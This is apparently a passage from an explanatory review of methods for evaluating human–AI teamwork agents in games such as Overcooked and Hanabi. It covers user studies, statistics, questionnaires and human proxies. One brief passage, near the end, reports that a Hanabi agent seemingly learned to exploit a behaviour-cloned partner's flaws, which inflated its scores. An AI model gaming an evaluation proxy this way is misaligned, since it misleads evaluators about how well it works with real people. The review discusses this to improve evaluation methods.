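Zhang and colleagues used this procedure to test an agent meant to help an unfamiliar person in an unfamiliar kitchen. In their training method, cross-environment co-play, they first train several self-play agents across many randomly generated kitchens and keep copies from early, middle and late in training, so the collection includes both clumsy and skilled partners. They then train a new agent with these partners, again in varied kitchens. The new agent also learns to predict the next state of the game, which requires it to anticipate its partner's move.

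After a tutorial round, the researchers randomly assigned each of their 73 participants to one of two Overcooked kitchens, Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring. Each person played one 200-tick game with each of six kinds of agent. The researchers had trained eight agents of each kind from different random seeds, and the program picked one of the eight for each game so that a single lucky training run couldn't decide the result.

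Four of the six kinds of agent had trained in the test kitchens. The co-play agents had never seen them, and neither had agents from an earlier method, cross-environment cooperation, which varies the kitchens but trains each agent only with copies of itself. Teams with a co-play agent still had the highest average score, significantly above teams with any of the other five kinds.

After each game, people rated on a five-point scale whether the agent adapted to them, was consistent, seemed human-like, got in their way and was frustrating. They also rated their enjoyment and the agent's ability to coordinate. They rated the co-play agents as more adaptive, less frustrating and less obstructive than the others. Zhang and colleagues chart the scores and ratings with significance marks but don't state the averages, so the direction of the results is clearer than their size.

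Zhang and colleagues compared the scores with Welch's t-test, which treats them as if different people had played with each agent. If people who scored well with one agent tended to score well with another, this test overstated the standard error, and a paired test would have given stronger evidence. They used a paired test for the ratings.

They also tested the agents without people, in cross-play and with human proxies.

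| Partner | Kitchens | Highest average score |
|---|---|---|
| Separately trained agents of the same kind | Five standard kitchens | Co-play |
| Separately trained agents of the same kind | 100 new generated kitchens | Co-play |
| Human proxies | Five standard kitchens | Co-play |
| 73 people | Two of the standard kitchens | Co-play |

The same agent came first in every test, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to choose an agent before recruiting people. But this doesn't show that cross-play or proxies would rank the other agents correctly. The study with people also left out ordinary self-play agents, whose results with copies of themselves are the most misleading. And an agent that moves efficiently and keeps the pots full would raise the score with almost any partner, so it could come first in every test without being especially good at working with people.

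### Three studies with different designs

Three other Overcooked studies from 2025 and 2026 tested new agents with people. Li, Shi and colleagues tested an agent called TALENTS in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025). In *Beyond Partner Diversity*, Wei Sheng and Rohan Paleja tested influence-based team steering with one or two people per team. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), Kang, Lee and colleagues tested a method that penalises training partners for entering chosen states, so that the partners learn different routes around the kitchen.

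| | Zhang and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Sheng and Paleja | Kang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73 | 119 | 30 | 40 |
| Kinds of agent | 6 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Kitchens per person | 1 of 2 | 1 of 3 | All 3 | All 5 |
| Games per person | 6 | 3 | 9 | 35 |
| Length of a game | 200 ticks | 2,400 ticks, or 4 minutes | 400 ticks, with no time limit on moves | 60 seconds |
| Measures besides score | Seven ratings | Workload, fluency, trust, coordination, satisfaction | Fluency, trust, satisfaction, work balance, workload | Collisions, one rating |

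TALENTS sorts its training partners' behaviour into types. During a game, it compares each type's predicted moves with the partner's actual moves and keeps updating its estimate of the partner's type. A long game suits it because it has time to adjust. Li and colleagues also wanted to reduce the influence of chance on each score, since one soup served just before or just after the end of a very short game can change the result considerably.

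TALENTS teams scored significantly higher than teams with either of the other two agents (p = 0.003 for the overall difference among the three). People also rated TALENTS higher for fluency and trust than an agent trained simply to do well with a varied population. Li and colleagues don't report a significant difference in these ratings between TALENTS and the third agent, GAMMA, which was trained with partners produced by a generative model.

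The number of people included in each analysis can be calculated from the published statistics. Each person played with three agents in one of three kitchens, so this type of analysis has 2 × (n − 3) error degrees of freedom, where n is the number of people. Li and colleagues report 166 for the scores and 122 for the ratings, which implies 86 and 64 people. They recruited 119 but removed games by inactive players and answers from people who failed trap questions. The ratings therefore come from little more than half the people recruited, and these people may have been more careful than the rest.

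Sheng and Paleja removed time pressure by advancing the game only after every player had chosen an action, so the agent couldn't gain by acting faster. Nobody was allowed to talk. Each person or pair played in three kitchens with one agent, completed a questionnaire, then moved on to the next agent.

Sheng and Paleja's agent had learned from extra rewards for actions that made useful follow-up by a teammate more likely. With one person, it scored significantly higher than two other agents, MEP and GAMMA, in a kitchen called Pipeline, where ingredients pass through a long chain of steps (251.4 points against 217.0 and 173.7, respectively). With two people, it scored significantly higher than both in Forced Coordination (479.1 points against 435.1 and 423.0). They report no significant advantage in the other four combinations of kitchen and team size.

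Only ten people played alone with an agent, but the Pipeline result is more convincing than one might expect from such a small sample because the test compares each person's own scores. Sheng and Paleja used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between each person's two scores. With ten people, the smallest possible p-value is 2/2¹⁰, or about 0.00195, which occurs only when all ten differences have the same sign. Correcting for two comparisons doubles it to 0.0039. This is the value reported for the comparison with GAMMA, so all ten people must have scored higher with the new agent.

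Kang and colleagues had 40 participants play 1,400 one-minute games in total, 40 for each combination of agent type and kitchen. The state-blocking agent had the highest average score in each of the five kitchens. Before averaging across kitchens, Kang and colleagues divided each score by the self-play agents' score in the same kitchen, so that high-scoring kitchens wouldn't dominate the average.

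They also counted how often one player blocked the other's movement, per soup delivered. The state-blocking agent had the fewest such collisions and the highest average agreement with the statement "The AI partner and I coordinated well as a team". Counting collisions can reveal problems that the score misses, but the ratio is undefined if a team delivers nothing, and an agent that stands in a corner will have few collisions even though it isn't helping.

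In all four studies, the researchers' own new agent came first. No study included any of the other three new agents, and the published scores can't be used to rank the four agents because the studies used different kitchens, game lengths and, in some cases, recipes. Finding the best partner among them would require an independent test with the same people, kitchens and schedule.

### Why the team score is not enough

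A team's score is a poor measure of teamwork if one player can do most of the job. McDonald and Gonzalez had 23 human–AI pairs and 18 human pairs play 20 games of Overcooked in a copy of the Cramped Room kitchen, where either cook can carry out every step. The human pairs' scores improved, while the human–AI pairs' scores stayed level even though the people in them delivered a growing share of the dishes. McDonald and Gonzalez suggest this is because one player could do most of the job. The human–AI scores stayed well below the 7.5 dishes a game that the agent averaged when paired with a copy of itself.

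The level scores have other possible explanations. People might have taken over deliveries that the agent would have made just as quickly, or learned to help in one way while getting in the way in another. An evaluator can distinguish these explanations by measuring what each player achieves without the other:

gain from teamwork = S(π, h) − max{ S(π, idle), S(idle, h) }

Here π is the agent, h is the person, S is the average score, and "idle" is a cook who does nothing. Suppose two agents each score 120 with the same person.

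| | Agent with idle partner | Person with idle partner | Together | Gain from teamwork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 100 | 60 | 120 | 20 |
| Agent B | 40 | 60 | 120 | 60 |

Agents A and B earn the same team score when each plays with a person. Agent A is the stronger cook, and the person adds only one soup to what it would have delivered alone. Agent B delivers much less alone, but B and the person together deliver more than the sum of their separate scores. B is therefore better if an evaluator wants a partner that makes good use of a person's help.

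Running an agent with an idle partner costs almost nothing because it needs no people. The idle cook should stand out of the way, or the test will measure the obstruction. The result is best read as a minimum for what the agent can do alone, because an agent that has never encountered an idle partner may wait forever for it to take a dish, even if it could do the whole job in an empty kitchen. In a kitchen like Forced Coordination, where neither cook can finish a soup alone, both solo scores are zero, so the comparison is uninformative.

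Each player's share of the deliveries is a useful third check, but delivery is only the last step. A three-onion soup requires three trips with an onion, one with a dish and one to the serving area. If a team serves seven soups, a person might deliver five of them while the agent adds 18 of the 21 onions. In McDonald and Gonzalez's study, people seemed to prefer delivering dishes over supplying onions, so counting only deliveries would overstate their contribution. The evaluator should count every step and note which actions were useful, since moving an onion from one counter to another and back doesn't help the team make soup.

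Their volleyball study had a similar problem, although the players there were opponents. McDonald and Gonzalez used rally length as a measure of skill, because both sides need skill to keep the ball in the air. Rallies between a person and the agent lasted longer than rallies between two people, with maximum lengths of 1,169 and 538 ticks respectively. The longer rallies came largely from the agent's skill, so they don't show that people played better against it. Two copies of the agent often kept a rally going until the limit of 3,000 ticks, and when the agent played a person, the ball spent more time on the agent's side.

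### Questionnaires on fluency, trust and workload

Questionnaires can reveal effort and annoyance that the score doesn't reflect. Researchers usually measure fluency, trust and workload with several statements each, because the answer to any one statement depends heavily on how the person interprets it.

Fluency is how smoothly the players' actions fit together. In the TALENTS study, people rated from 1 to 7 how fluently the team worked, how natural the interaction felt and how synchronised they felt with the agent. The statements about trust covered the agent's reliability, commitment and abilities, and whether the person felt comfortable depending on it. These statements measure trust in a partner in one game, not whether the person would rely on the agent when a mistake could have serious consequences.

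Li and colleagues, and Sheng and Paleja, both measured workload with versions of the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire that covers mental demand, time pressure, effort, stress and how successful people felt. A high success score means a lighter workload, so the researcher has to reverse it before averaging it with the other scores.

Two statements included in both studies help with the problem of unequal contributions: "I had to carry the weight to make the team better" and "I was the most important member of the team". If people agree strongly with these statements but the agent did most of the cooking according to the log, they may be overlooking its work, or doing less visible work such as getting out of its way.

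People may trust one agent more than other agents but still trust it less than a human teammate. In Sheng and Paleja's teams of two people and one agent, participants rated both their human teammate and the agent, and every agent received lower trust ratings than the human. However, the two people could have known each other or talked before the game, an advantage the agent did not have.

### Two scales tested on 409 people

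Many researchers write their own statements for people to rate or borrow a few from earlier work, which makes ratings hard to compare across studies. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026) developed two general scales and tested them on 409 people: 94 students who played Hanabi, 182 people who used a chatbot to check facts and 133 drivers who used a trip planner for electric cars.

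The Perceived Cooperativity Scale measures how good a partner seems at working together. Its items come from a theory of joint activity that lists what a good partner does, such as making its intentions clear, behaving predictably and responding to guidance. The Teaming Perception Scale measures whether the person felt part of a team. Its nine items are split evenly between the team as a whole, the person's own contribution and the partner's contribution. Both scales use answers from 1 to 6 and have versions for human partners.

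Each Hanabi player played two games with another person, two with a rule-based program and two with a learned agent. The program's rules came from human play. The learned agent had trained with the rule-based program, and agents trained with a single partner often play badly with other partners.

| Partner | Perceived cooperativity, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| Another person | 4.1 |
| Rule-based program | 3.7 |
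| Learned agent | 2.4 |

All the differences were significant, but the gap between the two programs was about three times as large as the gap between the rule-based program and a person. After the games but before completing the questionnaire, players learned what kind of partner they had played with, so this knowledge could explain some of the difference between people and programs. It can't easily explain the difference between the two programs, since both were artificial.

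A scale also needs items that measure the same thing. The usual test is Cronbach's alpha, which for items with similar spreads is approximately

α = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

where k is the number of items and r is the average correlation between them. Fourteen items with an average correlation of 0.5 give an alpha of 0.93. Three items with the same correlation give only 0.75, so a short scale has to be more consistent to reach the same value.

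Attig and colleagues began with 15 items for perceived cooperativity and dropped one that fitted poorly and left people unsure how to answer. The remaining 14 had an alpha between 0.90 and 0.96 in every sample. The full teaming scale was also internally consistent, with alphas between 0.81 and 0.93, but its three items about the person's own contribution reached only 0.37 to 0.50 in Hanabi. With three items, an alpha of 0.40 means an average correlation between items of about 0.18. Researchers using the teaming scale for games should rely on the total score or the items about the team as a whole, not on the three contribution items alone.

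The cooperativity scale has high internal consistency, but it may not measure cooperation itself. Its scores correlated strongly with ratings of the partner's competence, at 0.74 on average and 0.84 for human partners in Hanabi. Someone who thinks a partner plays well will probably also rate that partner as cooperative. The scale can show that people found one agent a better partner than another, but evaluators still need the game log to find out why.

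### When scores and ratings disagree

In Hawili and colleagues' arena game, the expert who had beaten the top learned team also played three games with learned agents as teammates. The team won two of the three, but the expert rated both fluency and trust at 1 out of 7, a problem that the win rate alone would not have shown.

Three games give little evidence of how strong the mixed team was, since two wins in three are compatible with a true win rate anywhere from 9% to 99%. The ratings come from a single person who also led the game's development. Still, they fit the earlier finding that when a stranger replaced one member of a learned team, the other four agents kept almost exactly the same positions. A person who joins such a team has to adapt to teammates that don't visibly adapt in return. The researchers could test whether the expert helped the team win by replaying the same openings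 with a learned agent in the expert's place.

*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), a larger study, found a similar conflict. Siu, Peña and colleagues had people play with a rule-based program and with a learned agent trained by other-play, the method meant to prevent arbitrary conventions. Scores did not differ by a statistically significant amount, but people clearly preferred the rule-based partner. Five years later, Attig and colleagues' results with different programs were consistent with this preference. They had predicted it because people can more easily understand and anticipate a program whose rules come from human play.

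Both Hanabi studies compared one learned agent with one rule-based agent, and in the four Overcooked studies people rated some learned agents well above others, so these findings don't mean that people dislike learned agents in general. A non-significant difference in score also doesn't prove that two partners are equally effective. To claim that, researchers have to decide in advance what range of differences would be too small to matter and show that the confidence interval for the difference lies within that range.

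The score can also influence ratings, because people watch it rise during the game. If an agent earns more points and higher ratings, the ratings may partly reflect the result. The evaluator can compare ratings from games with similar scores, or collect ratings before showing the final score. In the expert's arena games, the ratings were low despite two wins, so they reflected something other than the result.

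When people dislike a high-scoring partner, the next step is to find out why. If the agent does equally well with an idle partner, people may feel useless. If their workload is high and they repeatedly give way in the log, they are probably working around the agent. When people like a low-scoring partner, the agent may be following their lead and contributing little. Comparing the team's score with the person's solo score would reveal this.

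Averaging scores and ratings into one number would hide all this. Researchers should decide which measure comes first based on the agent's purpose, and do so before they see the data. An extra 5% of output from a warehouse robot may not be worth constant frustration for the people who have to work beside it all day. People might reasonably accept an unpleasant program that helps to coordinate a rescue if it saves more lives, but even that program could fail in practice if nobody trusts it and people ignore it or switch it off.

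### Who adapted to whom

An agent can get good scores and ratings without adapting to its partner, because people readily adapt to it. In the kitchen with two pots, an agent that always goes left scores an average of 0.3 a round with a person who goes right 70% of the time. If the person notices and starts going left every time, the team scores 1 a round. An agent that had learned to follow the person to the right could reach the same score, so an average over the later rounds wouldn't distinguish the two agents.

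Comparing the first game with later ones shows that a player adjusted, and replacing one player shows which. If a new person joins the agent that always goes left, the score falls back towards 0.3 and that person has to learn the agent's habit too. If the practised person joins an agent that always goes right, the score falls to zero at first, which shows that the person had learned one agent's habit and not a general way to coordinate.

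Li and colleagues ran a test of this kind without people, replacing the agent's partner halfway through a 2,400-tick game with one that had different preferences. TALENTS, which allows for a partner's type to change, adjusted its estimate of that type and kept scoring. A version that assumed one fixed type for the whole game scored less in the second half. In a test with people, a second participant could take over the human seat at the same point.

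The log offers another test, which is to look at the same position with different partners and see whether the agent acts differently. Zhang and colleagues did this with partners from early, middle and late in training. For each position s, they calculated

I(s) = ⅓ Σ_z Σ_a π(a | s, z) log[ π(a | s, z) / π̄(a | s) ]

where π(a | s, z) is how often the agent took action a in that position with a partner from stage z, and π̄ is the average over the three stages. If the agent behaves identically with all three, every ratio is 1 and the sum is zero. They used only positions that had occurred more than ten times with partners from every stage, and left out the first ten ticks, when the agent had little to go on.

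Chance can make this number slightly positive, so Zhang and colleagues shuffled the partners' labels 1,000 times and recalculated it each time. In all five standard kitchens, the real value was significantly higher than the shuffled values. In one position in Coordination Ring, for instance, the upper pot needed one more onion and the right-hand pot needed two. With a skilled partner, the agent put its onion in the nearer right-hand pot and left the partner to add the last one. With a less trained partner, it usually went to the upper pot, so that at least one soup would start cooking.

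This shows that the agent responded to how skilled other programs were. The evidence about people is less direct. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to estimate a partner's skill from the agent's internal state, then applied it to the games with people. Its estimates loosely matched people's reported experience with Overcooked. People also gave these agents the highest ratings for adapting to them. To confirm that the agents changed their behaviour to suit people, the researchers could repeat the calculation with experienced and inexperienced players in place of the three training stages. This would require many more games than the 73 people could play in half an hour.

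If an agent doesn't learn between games, any lasting change in the team's habits has to come from the person. McDonald and Gonzalez's agent was fixed throughout the 20 games, so people changed the division of labour. Whether that counts against the agent depends on how people will use it. Someone who works with the same agent every day has to learn its habits only once, and may soon stop noticing them. If an agent is paired with a new person every few minutes, nobody has time to learn its habits, so the first game is the one that matters.

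## Using models of people in place of people

People are slow and expensive to recruit, and their play changes as they learn. After the 2022 Hanabi study, Hu and colleagues reported that they couldn't collect enough human games to test each part of their method separately. With a human proxy, an evaluator can play thousands of games overnight and, after every change to the agent, repeat the test with the same openings and partner. Whether the results hold for people depends on how closely the proxy plays like them.

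### Behaviour cloning

The usual way to build a proxy is behaviour cloning, which trains a network to imitate recorded play:

1. Record games between people.
2. Split each game into one record per player, listing what the player had observed before each turn and what they then did.
3. Train a network to take that history and give a probability for every possible action.
4. Let the network play, either by taking the most probable action each time or by drawing actions at random with those probabilities.

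Training adjusts the network to reduce its average loss on the recorded actions:

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log π_θ(aₜ | hₜ)

hₜ is the player's history up to turn t, aₜ is the action the person took, N is the number of recorded actions, and θ is the set of the network's adjustable numbers. An action to which the network gave a probability of 90% adds 0.11 to the sum, while one to which it gave 10% adds 2.30.

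The choice in step 4 affects how closely the proxy plays like a person. If people in some position give a hint 60% of the time and discard a card 40% of the time, a clone that takes the most probable action always gives the hint. It loses the variety in human play, along with many occasional blunders. Hu and colleagues trained a clone on about 235,000 Hanabi games, and it always took its most probable action. It averaged 19.72 points when playing with a copy of itself, while the people in its training games had averaged 15.88.

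### How small errors grow

A clone learns only from positions that people reached in recorded games. One odd move can lead to a position that none of those games contain, where the network's next choice is little better than a guess and may lead to a position even less like the ones it learned from.

Suppose a clone makes an odd move 1% of the time in a game of 65 moves, about the length of a two-player Hanabi game. It has a 0.99⁶⁵, or 52%, chance of finishing the game without one. If it never returns to familiar positions after its first odd move, an average of 17 of the 65 moves, about a quarter of the game, fall outside its experience.

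One remedy is to let the proxy search ahead while keeping it close to human play. Hu and colleagues used a method called piKL, which weights each action by

P(a) ∝ π_clone(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ)

where Q(a) is the score the search expects after action a, and λ controls how closely the result follows the clone. Suppose the clone gives move A 80% and move B 20%, and λ is 2. If B is worth one point more, its probability rises only to 29%. If B is worth ten points more, perhaps because A would lose the game, it rises to 97%. The search corrects disasters and leaves most habits alone.

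Lowering λ produces a stronger player, so one clone can yield proxies of several skill levels. In the Hanabi study, a proxy playing with a copy of itself scored an average of 21.81 at λ = 10 and 22.66 at λ = 1. Although a good proxy takes little computation to use, building one can take a lot. Generating the games to train these proxies took 42 hours on 500 graphics processors.

The other remedy is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error for a reward, with a penalty for departing from human play. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, started from a clone and continued training it in self-play to minimise

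(1 − λ) × L_RL(θ) + λ × Σₐ π_clone(a) log[π_clone(a)/π_θ(a)]

The first term is the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss. The second is zero when the proxy plays exactly like the clone, and grows when the proxy rarely makes moves that the clone makes often. The researchers set λ between 0.1 and 0.3.

The effect was largest in three-player Hanabi, where losing all three lives means a score of zero. One clone scored zero in 75.82% of games with copies of itself, although no game in its training data had ended that way. The proxy made from it scored zero in 0.34% of games. When the researchers instead set λ to zero, the agents soon lost the ability to play well, even with copies of themselves, and they coordinated poorly with the proxies.

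### The Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge

Dizdarević and colleagues built these proxies so that different research groups could test Hanabi agents with the same human-like partners. They collected 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from the website hanab.live. All the players used the H-group conventions, a shared set of techniques and meanings for hints. The researchers made two proxies for two-player games and two for three-player games.

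The researchers released 3,079 of the games, 1,858 with two players and 1,221 with three, and kept the rest private. The proxies run on the researchers' server, so nobody can train an agent against them. A team that wants to test an agent registers its experiment in advance and receives a key for a single run of 1,000 games. The server sends the agent only what a player in its seat may see. In an optional second test, the agent predicts people's moves in unreleased games.

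Dizdarević and colleagues checked in three ways that the proxies were human-like. First, they paired the proxies with the original clones. These teams usually scored well, though some failed completely. The good scores show that the proxies had kept the clones' conventions, which was the purpose of the penalty.

Second, they measured how often a proxy's top-ranked move was the one a person had made. The two-player proxies were right 63% of the time, compared with 66% and 71% for their clones. The three-player proxies were right 43% and 44% of the time, compared with about 51% for the clones. Making the proxies more robust therefore reduced their accuracy somewhat.

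Third, they compared the habits of people and proxies. When a hint was available, people in two-player games gave one on 47% of turns and the proxies on 45% and 48%. The proxies also had about as much information as people did about the cards they played. These averages are reassuring, but the conventions may still differ, because two groups can hint equally often and mean different things by their hints. People didn't play with proxies in any of the three checks, and Dizdarević and colleagues say the ultimate validation requires that.

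The table shows the average scores of the first agents they tested.

| Agent | Human games used | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human proxies, for reference | Full collection | 22.76 | 20.86 |
| Off-belief learning, which discourages arbitrary conventions | None | 21.04 | Not tested |
| Agent trained to partner a clone | Released games | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Fictitious co-play, trained with many self-play agents | None | 14.01 | 11.55 |
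| Other-play | None | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| Clone improved by penalised reinforcement learning | Released games | 12.76 | 14.03 |
| Self-play | None | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the conventions | None | 9.91 | 14.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | None | 5.43 | 14.38 |
| Clone | Released games | 2.12 | 3.31 |

Of these agents, the clone trained on the released games predicted human moves best but was the worst partner. The agent trained as a clone's partner was one of the worst predictors, yet it came second in the two-player game. A low prediction loss is therefore weak evidence that a model can take a person's place for a whole game.

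The language model DeepSeek-R1 played only 100 games in each setting, and newer systems do much better. Chirra and colleagues had a language model write a policy that follows the H-group conventions, then trained a network in self-play while encouraging it to match that policy's moves. The best version averaged 21.75 with the two-player proxies, while off-belief learning averaged 19.70 in the same test.

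The proxies represent a narrow group of people. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (2026) notes that the released two-player games exclude scores below 13 and average 23.45, while another collection from the same website averages 18.52. The private training games also average about 23. An agent that does well in the challenge can play with a model of skilled people playing successful games with one family of conventions, but it may do much worse with a beginner.

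### Language models as simulated players

An evaluator can use a language model to simulate a person without any recorded games. The evaluator describes the person in a prompt, perhaps as a beginner who has never seen the kitchen, and asks the model for each move. According to *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026), social scientists and market research firms already use language models as a cheap way to simulate people.

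Models resemble people most closely in their average behaviour. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reviews studies in which models reproduced the overall pattern of human choices in games of trust, fairness and cooperation. But the results depended on the prompt, and some models were more cooperative and altruistic than people. The review also finds that more capable models are more deterministic, so they vary less than people do.

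*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reports that people and language models play standard games differently, and that the differences persist across model generations and prompting strategies. Training on human data helps, and the paper cites a model whose answers came 36% closer to the distribution of human answers after training on responses from past social-science experiments.

Weak players may be especially hard to simulate. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) asked models to judge how fair various games were. The researchers could instruct OpenAI's o3 to come close to the theoretically correct answers, but had more trouble getting GPT-5 to answer like a novice. This part of the study tested how models judge games rather than how they play them, and both models are now old. Still, an evaluator who wants to simulate beginners should check that the model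 makes beginners' mistakes.

Evaluators often validate simulated players by comparing averages, such as the mean offer in a bargaining game, with human data. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a review of validation methods, describes such checks. Matching averages isn't enough, however. In the kitchen with two pots, suppose half of people always go left and the other half always go right. A simulated player that chooses at random each round would match the human average exactly, even though no person plays that way.

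| Agent | With people | With the simulated player |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes left | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Goes where its partner went last round | Almost 1 | 0.5 |

With people, the second agent is nearly twice as good as the first, because each person has a stable habit that the agent can follow. The simulated player has no habits, so testing with it shows no difference between the agents.

Too little variety causes the opposite problem. For example, someone using the agents in Ezaki and colleagues' traffic game to predict human traffic would have expected one crowded road, but people spread out.

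### Partners with human limits

A proxy can also imitate the limits on human play without copying recorded moves. Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) did this in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, using a game in which two players land a spacecraft, one controlling the main engine and the other the side thrusters.

Their constrained partners see the game late, act after a further delay and need a short recovery before the next key press. On average, they respond to a change in the game after 140 to 190 milliseconds, depending on the partner. They also miss small changes in speed and tilt. All these limits come from studies of human perception and movement, and each partner learned the game under its own set.

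In a pilot, 20 people played the game alone, as did 45 constrained agents and 45 ordinary ones.

| Average | People | Constrained agents | Ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a side-thruster press | 299 ms | 280 ms | 47 ms |
| Length of a main-engine press | 562 ms | 353 ms | 98 ms |
| Side-thruster presses per second | 0.94 | 1.62 | 6.12 |
| Time to correct a tilt | 286 ms | 131 ms | 146 ms |
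| Score | 77 | 109 | 286 |
| Spread of scores between players (standard deviation) | 211 | 50 | 8 |

The constrained agents were closer to people than the ordinary agents were on 15 of 22 measures, but they still corrected tilts more than twice as fast as people and differed much less from one another. On a combined measure, the distance from people was 4.12 for the constrained agents and 7.41 for the ordinary ones, while two random halves of the human group were typically 1.19 apart. Reaction times and eyesight therefore account for part of what makes play look human, at least among these 20 beginners.

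### Checking the ranking

Evaluators mostly use proxies to decide which agent is better, so the most relevant check is whether people would put the same agents in the same order. Suppose five agents play with people and with two different proxies, and their teams earn these average scores:

| Agent | People | Proxy 1 | Proxy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150 | 240 | 146 |
| B | 146 | 180 | 149 |
| C | 120 | 170 | 118 |
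| D | 90 | 165 | 93 |
| E | 84 | 100 | 80 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orders agree:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of agents and d is the difference between an agent's two ranks. Proxy 1 gives the same order as people, so every d is 0 and ρ is 1. Proxy 2 swaps A and B, so each has d² = 1 and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

Proxy 1 is perfect by this measure, but it is badly wrong about the size of the differences. It puts A 60 points ahead of B, when the lead with people is only 4. It also makes C and D look almost equal, although C is 30 points better with people. An evaluator who relied on Proxy 1 might pay a lot for A's small advantage over B, or choose D over C to save a little money. Proxy 2 makes only one mistake in the order, and an evaluator who followed it would lose 4 points. The evaluator should compare the gaps between agents as well as their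 ranks.

Five agents are also too few for a convincing rank correlation. They can be ranked in 120 ways, five of which have a correlation of 0.9 or more with the human ranking, so a proxy that ranked them at random would do that well about 4% of the time. The human ranking is uncertain too. To see how much agreement is possible, the evaluator can split the people into two random groups and compare the groups' rankings. If the groups rank A and B differently, a proxy shouldn't be faulted for getting that pair wrong.

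In practice, stand-ins for the same kind of player can give considerably different test results. Chirra and colleagues tested their Hanabi agents with the challenge's proxies and with Will-Hanabi, a program written by the Hanabi community that also follows H-group conventions, in their simplest form. The table shows results for the four agents trained by conventional methods and for the best policies that a language model wrote without being given the conventions.

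| Agent | With the challenge's proxies | With Will-Hanabi |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Policies written by Claude Fable 5.1 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Off-belief learning, level 6 | 14.92 | 5.56 |
| Self-play | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| Self-play with more random exploration | 11.64 | 4.41 |

The rank correlation is 0.6, which unrelated rankings of five agents would reach about 17% of the time. The top two agents differ by less than half a point with one partner and by almost ten with the other. Only games with people can show which partner is the better guide, and the answer may depend on which people play.

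Fewer studies compare results from proxies with results from real people, and some check only whether the same agent comes first with both. Kang and colleagues' new Overcooked agent did, as did Zhang and colleagues'. But a proxy can inflate an agent's score. Hu and colleagues' simpler Hanabi agent averaged 23.19 with the clone it had trained with, but 16.73 with the 56 testers and 21.21 with experts. The researchers suspected that the agent had learned to exploit the clone's imperfections.

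A model standing in for a person can be wrong about which agents people prefer, as well as about the score. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), a Hanabi study with 241 people, found evidence against the assumption that people prefer agents with higher cross-play scores. However, agents trained by off-belief learning got some of the highest ratings and some of the highest scores.

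### The planned 100-person study

Simmons and colleagues write that the agreement between cross-play rankings and results with people "is rarely tested directly". They plan to test it with 100 people in the spacecraft game. Each person will play 20 games alone, 20 with each of four kinds of agent and then 20 more alone, which should take about 20 minutes in total. The researchers will train ten agents of each kind, and ten people will play with each agent. Participants will also rank the four kinds as partners.

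The study has ethical approval, but no results appear to have been published by early December 2026.

Even a clear result will be more informative about some pairs of agents than others. Averaged over all the artificial partners, the four kinds scored 251.7, 250.8, 244.4 and 227.7. The top three are so close that people could rank them in any order without contradicting the cross-play results. Cross-play mainly predicts that the fourth kind, trained with a single partner that was learning at the same time, will come last.

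The researchers could learn more by comparing the human results with those from each group of artificial partners separately. With the constrained partners alone, the agents trained with such partners led the next-best kind by 10.5 points, but not significantly. Similar gaps with people would support using constrained partners as proxies in this game.

### Proxies for development, people for claims

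During development, a proxy only has to be good enough to catch mistakes and narrow the choice of agents. An agent that fails with every plausible proxy isn't worth testing with people. Developers should use several proxies built in different ways, because an agent that does well with all of them is less likely to depend on one proxy's quirks. They should also keep at least one proxy out of training and tuning. If they try 50 versions of an agent and keep the one with the highest score, they are partly selecting for luck and for habits that suit the proxy used for scoring.

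Researchers need to test with people to support a claim about people. The proxies described here don't learn from one game to the next, while people may work around an agent's habits, lose patience or quit. Tests with a clone also can't reveal a tactic missing from the clone's data. For example, tests with a clone trained on human Go games from before the ring attack was discovered would almost certainly have missed that weakness in KataGo. Researchers who test only with proxies should name them in the claim, as in "scores 21 with proxies trained on H-group players".

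Proxies can still make a final test with people more precise. Suppose people play from 100 openings and a proxy plays from thousands, including those 100. The evaluator can estimate the average human result as

proxy's average over all openings + average of (person − proxy) over the 100 shared openings

The second term corrects the proxy's bias, so the proxy doesn't have to match people's results, only to do better or worse on the same openings as they do. If results with people and with the proxy have the same variance and their correlation across openings is r, the variance of the differences is 2(1 − r) times that of the human results. With r = 0.7, the 100 human games give about as much precision as 167 ordinary ones. With r below 0.5, this simple correction adds more noise than it removes, and the human games alone give a more precise estimate.
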